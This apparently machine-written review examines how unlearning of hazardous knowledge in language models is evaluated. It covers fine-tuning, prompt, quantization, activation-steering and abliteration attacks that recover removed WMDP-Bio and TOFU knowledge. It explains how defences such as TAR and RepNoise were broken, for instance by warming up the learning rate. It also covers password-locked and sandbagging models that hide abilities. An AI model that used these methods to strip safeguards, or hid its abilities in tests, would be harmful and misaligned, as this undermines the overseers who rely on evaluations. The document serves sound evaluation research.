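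In the main experiment, how well retraining recovered the birth years depended on the unlearning method. Deeb and Roger's recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy. It was high for RMU but below 35% for two other methods, one that raises the model's error on the facts and one that trains it on wrong answers. If the original model got nearly everything right, a model with no knowledge would have a rate about that low. All three unlearned models had the same retraining on the same facts. This retraining taught the other two little or nothing about the held-out people, so it very probably revealed birth years the RMU model had kept rather than teaching them.

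Deeb and Roger could not run the same check on facts from pretraining, where they found recovery rates of at least 88%, because no version of Llama 3 8B was trained without text about the twentieth century. Their argument there depends on how well they chose the facts. It helps that the original model gets the same retraining, because any general improvement at multiple-choice tests then raises both scores in the ratio.

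Small flaws in the lists can change the result. In an early version, some names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining seemed to recover the information after all three kinds of unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods. It isn't obvious why the duplicates had this effect, since one birth year doesn't help predict the other. Anyone who builds a new set of "independent" facts should probably test it first on a model that was never trained on them.

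Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, remove the answer from the training text instead. They assume that an attacker can get some of the forgotten material, or public text on related subjects, but nothing that states the answer. In one experiment, they train Phi-1.5 on ten TOFU authors and then make it unlearn them. For each author, they choose one book, delete every question that mentions it from the relearning data, and test whether the retrained model can produce the title. Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, one of the ten, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. The unlearned model completed a list of his books with "Tensor Law", but after retraining on questions that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, it wrote "Le Petit Sultan".

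Nobody could guess the title of a book that doesn't exist, so this is strong evidence of retained knowledge, even without a comparison to a model that never saw the data. Hu and colleagues did the same with Llama-2-7B and Harry Potter, deleting every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger" and testing whether the model could still produce the name. In both experiments, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning. On TOFU, the success rate fell when the attack trained the model for more than 40 steps.

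Their experiment on WMDP is weaker. They collected public articles related to 15 of the questions and had GPT write general background paragraphs from them, making sure that none contained a direct answer. They then asked 70 questions without the answer options and had GPT-4 grade the replies. On one question about influenza, the grade fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after training on two public articles. But the grade measures a reply's relevance, and the unlearned model had replied with a garbled list of word fragments. Any training that taught the model to write fluent paragraphs about viruses again would have raised the grade, even if the facts were wrong.

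Hu and colleagues explain their results by topic, arguing that training on related text helps the model recover what it seemed to have forgotten. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that topic plays a limited part and attributes most of the effect to sentence structure. Text with the same form as the forgotten material can bring it back even when the subject is different. If that is right, an evaluator can choose training text that has the same form but is far from the forgotten topic, so that fine-tuning has very little chance to teach the model the forgotten material. Feng and colleagues' finding about matching formats also suggests that form matters.

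### The same training for a model that never knew

The most direct control is to attack a retain-only model in the same way. This is rarely possible with large language models, but small image classifiers take little compute to train. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They had these models unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes, and trained other models from scratch without those pictures.

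The pictures were chosen to be unusual because a model that has seen thousands of other aeroplanes will recognise an ordinary one whether or not it was in the training data. Accuracy on ordinary pictures therefore can't show whether the model forgot them. On the unusual pictures, the retain-only model was right a little less than half the time. Many of the unlearned models scored about the same, which by the usual standard would mean unlearning had worked.

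Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model on the retain set alone, without any of the forgotten pictures. For several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while the retain-only model stayed at about 50%. Both kinds of model had started with almost the same score and had the same extra training, so the difference must come from something the unlearned models had kept.

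The control also shows when training teaches the model something new. When Siddiqui and colleagues added up to 100 of the forgotten aeroplanes to the training data and tested on the others, the retain-only model's accuracy rose slightly, presumably because training on some odd aeroplanes helps a little in recognising others. It did not rise when the forgotten pictures came from all ten classes. Without the retain-only model, an evaluator could not have known that some of the recovery in the aeroplane experiment was ordinary learning.

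Siddiqui and colleagues' measurements of the weights fit the same explanation. The unlearned models that recovered most easily usually had weights close to the original model's. The researchers also mixed the original and unlearned weights in varying proportions. For the vulnerable methods, accuracy held up in every mixture, whereas it collapsed between the original and the retain-only model. The vulnerable methods had evidently made small changes to the original solution, which a little further training could reverse.

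These are small models that sort pictures into ten classes, and unlearning 500 photographs is a much better defined task than unlearning virology. The experiment therefore can't establish how much of a language model's recovery comes from knowledge it kept. But it shows that two models can perform equally badly on the unlearned material and then differ after the same harmless training.

### How fast fine-tuning teaches

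When there is no retain-only version of the model under attack, other models that don't know the forgotten material can give a rough idea of how much training is needed to teach it. If an unlearned model needs thousands of times less training, it is probably not learning the material from scratch.

The best comparison for WMDP-Bio comes from O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Before the attack, these models trailed the ordinary model by about nine points on the harder multiple-choice questions. When rating each answer separately, they scored 24% and 27%, against 36% for the ordinary model. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on two passes through the WMDP-Bio forget set, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and report that the models substantially resisted the attack throughout. A later study of protein models interprets the same result less favourably, as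 evidence that up to 10,000 steps restore the lost performance. On either reading, closing a gap of about ten points took thousands of steps of training on directly relevant papers.

Łucki and colleagues' RMU model gained 32 points from fine-tuning on ten texts. Their longest run took 3,000 steps on 1,000 examples, and at that rate ten texts would take 30 steps. Even if each text filled the 2,048-token window that O'Brien and colleagues used, the ten would total about 20,000 tokens, or about 1/15,000 of 305 million.

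The comparison is rough because Zephyr is a different and more capable model, and because the filter was broad. The filter removed more than 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, including many harmless ones, so the filtered models may lack background that would have helped them learn the hazardous material. A model that lacked only the hazardous knowledge might learn it faster, though probably not 15,000 times faster.

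O'Brien and colleagues also made a closer comparison, using models of the same size and design. They suppressed the ordinary model's biology knowledge with circuit breaking, the approach behind representation rerouting. They then fine-tuned that model and the filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. The suppressed model quickly recovered its hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. Since the Wikipedia text didn't improve the models that lacked the knowledge, it probably didn't teach that knowledge to the suppressed model.

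*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, provides a second yardstick. The researchers trained models that read proteins as strings of letters and predict missing letters. They trained five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses, using about 315 billion tokens per run. Comparing each filtered model with its unfiltered twin shows how much ability the filtered model lost and when fine-tuning has restored it.

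Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins closed the gap in predicting missing letters within 1.4 billion tokens at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Smaller models needed less. Full recovery is therefore cheap, but it takes far more text than the attacks on unlearned language models.

The amount of text a model needs to catch up depends on what it is missing. For one group of viral proteins, mostly from viruses that infect bacteria, the 650-million-parameter model needed roughly a billion tokens. For influenza A and most other viruses that infect humans, it had already caught up by the first check, after 500 steps and about 131 million tokens, so the true figure could be much smaller. No single token threshold therefore separates a rise due to recovery from one due to teaching.

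Maiwald and colleagues also provide the clearest case of information injection in any of these studies. Besides predicting missing letters, the models can estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Their score on this task is the correlation between their ranking of mutations and laboratory results. On viral proteins, the largest filtered model scored 0.141, about 0.116 below its unfiltered counterpart. Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. Its score on viral proteins rose to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap.

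The model had never seen a viral protein, so it had nothing to recover. It had learned to do the task better, and this helped with viral proteins as well. For an unlearned model with the same scores, the usual formula would give a recovery of 63%. The unfiltered twin, which served as the control, also improved with the same training and ended up 0.091 ahead, keeping most of its original advantage.

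These results come from one protein model design, with a single training run for each version, and the token counts don't carry over to language. The lesson about the recovery formula still applies to language models, because it depends only on comparing the model after the attack with the original model before the attack.

### Comparing scores after the same training

A controlled test gives the unlearned model and an ignorant model identical training, and compares where they end up:

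excess = unlearned model's score after training − ignorant model's score after the same training

Suppose that fine-tuning raises an unlearned model's score from 30% to 58%, and raises the score of a model never trained on the material from 40% to 46%. The unlearned model finishes 12 points higher, so it had kept some knowledge of the material. Comparing the rises of 28 and 6 points would overstate the difference as 22 points, because 10 of the unlearned model's 28 points only brought it up to the other model's starting score.

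*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) uses this kind of excess for image classifiers, with a retrained model as the reference. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's test on language models. To deal with the problem of starting scores, it instead compares versions of two unlearning methods that have almost the same accuracy on the forgotten facts before the attack. This comparison can show that one method holds up better than the other, but not how much either has really forgotten.

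A positive excess is good evidence of retained knowledge if the two models are otherwise alike. A more capable unlearned model might learn faster than the ignorant one. Unlearning can also damage a model and slow its learning, which would make the excess too small. If both models reach 58%, the attack has probably taught them so much that it hides any difference between them. This result isn't evidence that the unlearned model had forgotten, so the evaluator should repeat the test with less training or with text further from the answers.

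Without a comparison model that never learned the material, a high score after fine-tuning shows only that this much training can bring the model to that level. The score is better evidence of retained knowledge when the training was brief and the texts didn't contain the answers. If ten general biology texts restore hundreds of answers, there is little doubt that the model retained them. There would be a great deal of doubt after training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, because those texts could have taught the answers.

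The attacks by Che and colleagues, in which fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt on 64 of 65 models, are much closer to the small end. None used more than 400 texts. If each WMDP-Bio question rested on one paper in the forget set, 400 random papers from that set would cover about 21 questions, worth less than two percentage points. Related papers and test-taking tricks could add to that, but hardly enough to explain gains of 30 or 40 points. These effects could explain some of the cases where fine-tuning beat the best prompt by only a point or two.

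## When do other attacks recover what fine-tuning misses?

A fine-tuning attack can also recover too little, which makes the unlearning look more thorough than it was. Since 2024, researchers have reported several other attacks that bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge, using, for example, a block of Hindi text, lower numerical precision or a shift in the activations. These results contradict the claim that fine-tuning recovers at least as much as any other attack only if someone also ran a fine-tuning attack of comparable effort on the same model and recovered less. A prompt that recovers 27 points doesn't contradict that claim if fine-tuning would have recovered 35.

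Effort here includes the materials an attacker needs as well as computing time. An attacker with the original model or the correct answers has a large advantage over one with only ten biology papers.

### Hidden abilities of a known size

Nobody knows how much knowledge an ordinary unlearned model has left, so an attack's score doesn't show how much the attack missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. A model's score with the password shows what it can do. They then fine-tuned the model without using the password and measured how close it came to that score.

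The experiments used password-locked models of about seven billion parameters and four main tasks: coding, mathematics, MMLU questions and critiques of faulty code. In coding and mathematics, a few good worked answers, often just one, restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

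*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) compared how well prompting and training recovered abilities from two versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that sandbagged, or hid their true ability in tests, unless given a password. The first version underperformed on many tasks. A range of prompts raised its scores less than those of an ordinary small model that wasn't sandbagging, but training on a single correct demonstration of a task always raised its score above what it got with the password. The second version underperformed only on computer-security puzzles. Prompting raised its score on these by 8 points, and training on one demonstration raised it by about 35.

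The password itself raised scores by only 13 points on those puzzles, so more than half of the 35-point gain was not hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues also kept the stage of training with the largest gain, which favours lucky results. In noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so models could copy the winning moves from a demonstration. One demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score, including models that had no hidden ability.

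*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. The paper used circuit breaking to make some of its locked models harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the hidden ability of models with and without circuit breaking, while steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning revealed what the circuit-broken models could do.

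All three studies compare attacks on the same models, and their results generally favour fine-tuning. But a locked model has an intact ability behind a simple switch, whereas unlearning may damage the ability itself. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock by training. Greenblatt and colleagues say their own locked models are a poor test of prompting because they made no special effort to harden the models against jailbreaks.

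### Why a training run falls short

In the same experiments, fine-tuning sometimes failed, most often because the training text was unsuitable. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers written by Llama-7B, a weaker model, they became better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their scores with the password, no matter how many answers the training included. Training on a subject that wasn't locked was also not very effective.

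Taylor and colleagues found that training on one task often unlocked others in the broadly locked model, but not in the narrowly locked one. Training the models to stop refusing requests unlocked neither model. An evaluator who fine-tunes an unlearned model only on Wikipedia could similarly miss knowledge of virology if the unlearning suppressed that subject and little else.

Reinforcement learning can't recover an ability if the model never answers correctly, because the model learns only from rewards for its own answers. Greenblatt and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so if every attempt was wrong, the rewards were all equal and didn't indicate how the model should change. This approach recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a small model that almost never solved a problem, and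 it recovered nothing from models locked to produce random tokens.

Ordinary fine-tuning avoids that problem because the text supplies the right words. It can still fail to recover the knowledge if the model memorises a handful of training texts. Once the model predicts them almost perfectly, the gradient is close to zero and the weights stop changing, even if the forgotten knowledge is still blocked. This may be why Dang and colleagues' unlearned models still scored near chance after training on five texts.

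Other fine-tuning runs use too little data, like Łucki and colleagues' five-example attack on the NPO model. The amount needed also depends on how the model was trained to hide the knowledge. In a toy experiment with 18-million-parameter models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking took two to four times as much data when the lock had been part of training from the start as when they had added it afterwards.

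Finally, training can damage the model before it recovers anything, as in the run by Dang and colleagues that lowered both the biology score and general knowledge.

### Hindi filler

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Zephyr-7B that scored about 30% on WMDP-Bio after unlearning with ELM. Adding a few paragraphs of meaningless Hindi placeholder text before each question raised the score to 57.3%. The original Zephyr scored 66.5%, so the filler recovered about 75% of the accuracy lost in unlearning.

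The filler contains no biology, so the model can't have learned any answers from it. Filler in English or Latin raised the score to about 40%, roughly what O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models score, so that gain could mostly be a restored ability to guess. Hindi filler raised the score well above that. Translating the questions into Hindi had no effect, so the language alone doesn't explain the result, and Jang and colleagues don't know what does. The effect also appeared in ELM versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, but not in models unlearned with any of the other seven methods they tested.

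Jang and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of these models, so their result can't show that fine-tuning would have recovered less. However, one model they tested was an ELM version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by Che and colleagues. Hindi filler raised its score by 22 points, from 32.5% to 54.7%. Che and colleagues report attacks on what may be a different checkpoint from the same ELM run, which scored 24% before any attack. Fine-tuning added more than 30 points, and the best tampering attack reached 71%, slightly above the original model's 70%, so the bound very probably holds here.

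The filler result is a bigger problem for the prompt-attack half of Che and colleagues' comparison than for the fine-tuning half. Their best prompt attack raised the ELM model from 24% to only 38%, even though the suite included gradient-guided searches. A paragraph of placeholder text did better without any search. So, at least for ELM, the prompts that fine-tuning matched or beat on 64 of 65 models were much weaker than the best available prompt.

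### Questions from a model that remembers

Sinha, Baser and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack*, used a second model that still knew the forgotten facts. They asked it a question, such as where Harry Potter studied, and told it to think step by step. They then turned each fact in its reasoning into a new question, and a person removed the unsuitable ones. The unlearned model received only the remaining questions, not the reasoning.

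Overall, 43% of the questions about Harry Potter succeeded against a version of Llama unlearned with a method called Opt-Out, as did 62.5% of the most direct ones. (The paper's abstract lists the 62.5% under a different method, WHP, but the results table lists it under Opt-Out.) Only 13% succeeded against a version of Mistral unlearned with UnStar.

Some of these successes are real leaks. When asked for the name of the school where Harry was sorted, the WHP model replied that it had no information about a school called "Hogwarts", a name that the question hadn't mentioned. But another question asked who had studied at Hogwarts for seven years, so the model leaked nothing by repeating the name in its denial. Sinha and colleagues score many answers by looking for keywords, which can't distinguish the two replies. They also report a 100% failure rate for RMU, although their example of its output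 is gibberish about birds and frogs.

The reasoning attack study didn't include a fine-tuning attack either. Lynch and colleagues' fine-tuning results can't substitute for one, because those tests used an earlier Harry Potter model and a different scoring method. The reasoning attack therefore shows that prompts can extract some facts from these models, but not whether fine-tuning would have extracted more.

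### Rounding the weights

Quantization can recover much of the knowledge that unlearning seems to remove, without any training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities. The unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. These figures compare models before and after quantization, not quantized models with fine-tuned ones, so they don't show whether quantization recovers knowledge that fine-tuning misses.

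In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested both quantization and fine-tuning. They used LoRA to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn part of TOFU, then simulated 4-bit quantization by rounding the LoRA weights. In a separate test, they fine-tuned some of the unlearned models for 50 steps on 200 general instructions unrelated to TOFU. They also merged the LoRA weights into the model and quantized the result with standard software. The table gives percentage accuracy on the forgotten questions. The merged models started from slightly different scores, shown in brackets.

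| Unlearning method | Before attack | Simulated 4-bit rounding | Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Standard 4-bit quantization after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8 | 26.2 | 43.6 | 1.4 (7.0) |
| SalUn | 1.1 | 5.1 | 22.2 | 0.9 (4.4) |
| SCRUB | 3.7 | 21.2 | 11.3 | Not reported |
| GradDiff | 0.8 | 15.1 | Not reported | 0.3 (4.3) |

Fine-tuning recovered more than rounding from two of the three models that had both, but less from the SCRUB model. The SCRUB result is technically a counterexample, but a weak one. The fine-tuning used only unrelated text, though training on the retained TOFU authors would have been an obvious next step. The gap of about 10 points also comes from a single run. When Khan and Sohel repeated the SalUn experiment with three random seeds, accuracy after simulated rounding ranged from 5.1% to 14.7%, a spread nearly as wide as that gap.

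The simulation has a more basic problem. Standard 4-bit quantization lowered the scores of all three merged models in the table. In the simulated 8-bit test, every model scored exactly zero, including one that had failed to unlearn and answered 63.6% of the questions correctly before rounding. Khan and Sohel conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless because its errors are too small to matter, but errors that small would have left that model's score almost unchanged. The fall to zero suggests that the simulated rounding broke something, so the 4-bit results from the same procedure are hard to trust.

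Rounding a merged model had the opposite effect from rounding a separate LoRA correction, so the outcome depends on what is rounded. Neither study shows that quantization generally recovers more than fine-tuning.

### Undoing a redirection

LUNAR is an unlearning method that retrains one weight matrix so that questions about forgotten material push the model's activations towards those it has when it responds that it doesn't know. Its makers reported that it withstood quantization and several attacks on the model's internals. In 2026, a researcher red-teamed LUNAR on a version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned facts from PISTOL, a set of invented legal contracts.

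The unlearned model answered about 5% of the questions correctly on the first try, but with 16 tries it got about 30% right at least once. If every question had the same 5% chance on each try, 16 tries would have succeeded on

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

of them. The lower figure means that the successes were concentrated in some questions, while on most of the others 16 tries produced nothing.

The researcher then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that overlapped enough with the correct one. After five passes through the data, it got 60% right on the first try. Reinforcement learning trains the weights, so this is itself a fine-tuning attack, not a recovery that fine-tuning missed. If anything, the result supports the bound. The model may also have learned some answers from the reward, since the reward was based on the correct ones and the published account mentions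 no held-out questions.

The other attack changed the activations without training. The researcher compared the model's average activations on questions it refused with those on questions it answered, and used the difference to cancel the redirection. This brought accuracy to 45%, less than reinforcement learning had achieved. When the researcher also had access to the original weights, they found the main direction in which unlearning had changed the matrix. Removing that direction restored accuracy to 100%. One direction can't hold the details of a set of contracts, so the model must have kept all of those details.

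That last attack recovered 40 points more than training did, but it used the original model, which reinforcement learning did not, and nobody ran ordinary fine-tuning on contract text. The comparison shows that one training run missed knowledge the model still had, but leaves open whether fine-tuning in general would miss it.

### Where fine-tuning clearly lost

Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment with code critiques is a firmer case. They used preference training, which rewards better answers over worse ones, to make the hidden critiques as good as possible, then tried to unlock the ability by fine-tuning on reference critiques. No matter how many reference critiques they used, the fine-tuned model scored well below its score with the password, probably because it couldn't imitate the reference critiques well.

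Since a password is only text in a prompt, a prompt recovered more from this model than a substantial fine-tuning attack did. This proves that fine-tuning on good examples does not always recover as much as the best prompt. The case is artificial, because an attacker would have almost no chance of guessing the password. The failure was also due to the training text. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained on critiques written by the strong model itself, the score came very close to the one with the password.

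In Che and colleagues' results, fine-tuning also recovered less than the best public prompt on one of 65 models and less than the private attack on five. These comparisons are fair, since the test was the same and the attacks were all short, but they don't show whether longer fine-tuning would have reversed the result.

The best prompt attack gained four points more than the best tampering attack on the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which hadn't unlearned anything. The model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio without any attack, 75% under the prompt attack and 71% under the tampering attack. It wasn't one of the 65, which consist of eight checkpoints for each of the eight methods and a TAR model released by its developers. The extra points must have come from something like better test-taking or easier access to ordinary knowledge, and a prompt could beat fine-tuning by a similar margin on an unlearned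 model for the same reason.

### Which tampering attacks to include

When researchers followed up a failed fine-tuning attack, a different fine-tuning run usually recovered what the first had missed. Training on better critiques unlocked the critique model, and training on more examples restored the models that five texts had barely changed. A suite should therefore vary the training before it adds more exotic attacks. At least one run should train on correct answers to questions about the forgotten topic, excluding the facts used for scoring, because demonstrations of the task were the most reliable way to unlock hidden abilities. Another should train on unrelated text. Each run should continue until the score stops rising or general ability starts to fall.

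The suite also needs an attack that doesn't depend on training, and orthogonalization is the best candidate. It did far better than fine-tuning on three of Dang and colleagues' models, and a similar approach fully restored the LUNAR model. Orthogonalization takes little compute, adds almost no new knowledge to the model, and fails for different reasons from fine-tuning.

Quantization belongs in the attack suite mainly because people will quantize the model anyway. The evaluator should test the formats and software that users are likely to use, rather than simulate quantization. Reinforcement learning is harder to justify for factual questions, where the evaluator already has correct answers to train on. It makes more sense for tasks such as writing complex code, where checking an answer is easier than producing a good one.

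Dropping the prompts is still risky. If the evaluator runs both the prompts and the fine-tuning and reports the highest score, no prompt in the suite can exceed that score, however well the fine-tuning works. The evaluator can also try the prompts on the fine-tuned model, since Hofstätter and colleagues' results suggest that combining techniques reveals more. For a model unlearned with ELM, it would be sensible to start with a prompt that includes a few paragraphs of Hindi.

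## What happens when defenders optimise against the suite?

Most of the unlearned models described so far came from people who weren't trying to beat the attacks that others later ran on them. But once a suite becomes a standard test, developers want a good score on it, so they may train a model against its attacks, or try many settings and keep the version that scores best.

When defenders optimise against the suite, a low score may mean that even the best possible attack recovers little, or that the gap between what that attack recovers and what the suite recovers (the obscurity) has grown.

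Suppose the suite recovers 38 points from a model and the best possible attack would recover 40. A developer could bring the suite's score down to 5 by either of two methods. One is to remove knowledge until no attack recovers more than 7 points. The other is to leave the knowledge in place and find a change that stops the suite's attacks. The best possible attack would then still recover 40 points, and the obscurity would rise from 2 to 35. Training and tuning lower the score by whichever method is easier, and blocking a few known attacks is often easier than removing knowledge.

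Fabien Roger, who developed the test on held-out facts with Aghyad Deeb, has argued that fine-tuning attacks can still work when defenders optimise against them. Roger expects fine-tuning to favour the attacker much more than jailbreaking does. Finding a jailbreak for a well-defended model is tedious, and the defender can patch each one. With fine-tuning, a little effort gets the attacker a lot further, and individual attacks are much harder to patch. Roger therefore thinks it hopeless to make a model resist someone who has its weights and decent resources. This is bad news for anyone releasing a model, but it keeps the test usable, because if nobody can block fine-tuning, a model that still can't recall the facts afterwards has probably lost them. The argument only works if evaluators try the obvious variations, such as a better learning rate or LoRA, both of which had already broken published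 defences.

### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes a simulated attack part of the training. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe two stages. The first resembles RMU. The second repeats a short cycle. The program runs a fine-tuning attack on the current weights and measures how much unwanted behaviour has returned. It then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the same attack would achieve less. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give the quantity that this training minimises, which in simplified form is

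loss(θ) = E[L_TR(a(θ))] + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the weights, a(θ) is the weights after simulated attack a, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is high when the attacked model has regained the unwanted behaviour, L_retain is high when the model has lost other abilities, and λ sets the balance between them. Kuo and colleagues use the version of TAR that protects refusals, but the version for hazardous knowledge also trains against simulated attacks. The developers choose these attacks in advance, and the loss does not reward resistance to any others, so the model resists other attacks only if they happen to work in a similar way.

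Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR with 28 attacks and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues reran three of these attacks on a released TAR model, using the original code and settings but five different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. The model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio before the attacks. In the original tests, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. In the reruns, the most successful run of each attack raised it above 60%, close to the score before unlearning.

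An attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result, so it is reasonable to report the best of five runs in an evaluation. If each run has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%.

Small changes made the attacks more reliable. Qi and colleagues replaced the original training code with a widely used public version, kept the settings, and succeeded more consistently. When they investigated why some of the original attacks had failed, they found that large gradients in the first few steps made the loss rise sharply, and the resulting updates probably damaged the model. They therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first 100 steps, rather than the 30 used in one of the original attacks, and then lowered it gradually. The spike in loss largely disappeared, and the attack recovered most of the score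 every time. TAR had apparently made the first steps of training unstable without removing the knowledge. The same schedule also worked with text from the retain set, which shouldn't have taught the model any hazardous biology.

TAR was the only method that largely resisted fine-tuning in Che and colleagues' suite, but no run there lasted more than 50 steps. That is too short for an attack that spends 100 steps raising its learning rate, so some of the resistance they measured may have come from the same early instability.

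The original evaluation also reported the average over all 28 attacks, which hid TAR's worst failures. Twenty of the attacks fine-tuned the model on the same biology text with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which largely defeats TAR, as Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves found. If the two LoRA attacks recovered 35 points each and the other 26 recovered 2, the average would be about 4 points, even though an attacker could recover 35 by choosing LoRA.

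Qi and colleagues had similar results with a version of RepNoise meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but their code always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful result was almost the same as for a model without the defence. Training on just 100 harmless examples also restored much of the harmful behaviour.

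TAR's released models fit Roger's contrast between prompts and fine-tuning. The first release scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and read the answers from the full replies. The second release no longer had this weakness, although it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. But the reruns with new random seeds defeated this second release.

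Defences against fine-tuning can also fail against attacks that involve no training. Kuo and colleagues tested "abliteration", which finds the direction in a model's activations that leads to refusals and removes it from the weights. On one set of harmful requests, this raised the success rate from 5% to 26% for a model defended with TAR. For SEAM, a defence designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, the rate rose from 2% to 73%. These figures somewhat overstate the attack's strength, because a request counted as a success if any of 96 settings worked. Kuo and colleagues then added abliteration to the training of the defences, which cut the success rates of their attacks by 10% to 20%.

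### Tuning against a weak attack

An experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows what can happen when developers choose a defence's settings by its score on one attack. It used a version of TAR and a second defence, Booster, which trains the model so that a simulated step of harmful training makes less progress. The attack was deliberately weak, with at most 64 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on data that was only 2% harmful.

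They first tried 40 settings of the weak attack on each undefended model and kept the strongest. They then searched for the defence settings that left the model least harmful after that attack. Finally, they searched for the best settings of both the weak attack and a full-strength one against the tuned defences.

When Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster on Qwen3-8B, the harmfulness score after the weak attack fell from 0.56, apparently the result with the default settings, to 0.07. The drops were smaller for Booster on Llama-3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.41, and for TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 0.39 to 0.22. Under the full-strength attack, every version of both defences, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82.

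The 0.07 probably doesn't depend on one attack setting, since they searched the weak attack's settings again after tuning the defence. Tuning did produce resistance to an attacker with 64 steps and very little harmful data. That resistance could help a company that offers fine-tuning as a service and can limit what its customers do, but it gives almost no protection once the weights are public. An evaluator whose suite contained only the weak attack would have seen harmfulness fall by seven-eighths and had no sign of the failure.

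These defences protect refusals and don't try to remove knowledge, so their scores could improve only through blocking. An unlearning method could also improve its score by removing knowledge, which makes the results of tuning harder to interpret.

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack for longer. They surveyed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and found that each one assumes a limited attacker, for example one who moves the weights only a short distance or trains for a few steps. The defender has to choose a defence before releasing the model, and the attacker can then decide how long to train.

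They then applied six of the defences to each of four models, and fine-tuned the resulting models on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three passes at each of three learning rates. One of the six defences was a method for unlearning hazardous biology, which they adapted to unlearn harmful answers instead. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the 0-to-1 StrongREJECT scale.

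Even a tiny increase would count in that total, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one. Elsewhere, however, a defence called VAA kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness low at every checkpoint, and some other models became more harmful only as they lost general ability. So Roger's "hopeless" doesn't apply to every pairing of a defence with a fixed attack. But Zloczower and colleagues varied only the length and the learning rate, so they didn't show that VAA would withstand an attacker who changed the training text or the objective.

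Defenders can respond by adding more simulated attackers to training. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a defence trained against stronger simulated attacks, and reports that its advantage over other defences persists as the real attack gets longer. It also tests PATCHER against four kinds of adaptive attack and suggests adding simulated attackers with other learning rates and optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes). Roger similarly expected that TAR's developers could extend it to resist ordinary LoRA, because its training takes a list of attacks as input. Defenders can therefore defend against some fine-tuning attacks, but they haven't shown that a longer list eventually covers the variations an attacker would think of.

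### Editing where fine-tuning rarely reaches

RepSelect is the strongest evidence against Roger's view. Its developers, Filip Sondej, Yushi Yang and Adam Mahdi, also tuned it against a fine-tuning attack, but it works by changing a different part of the weights from the one the attack mostly changes.

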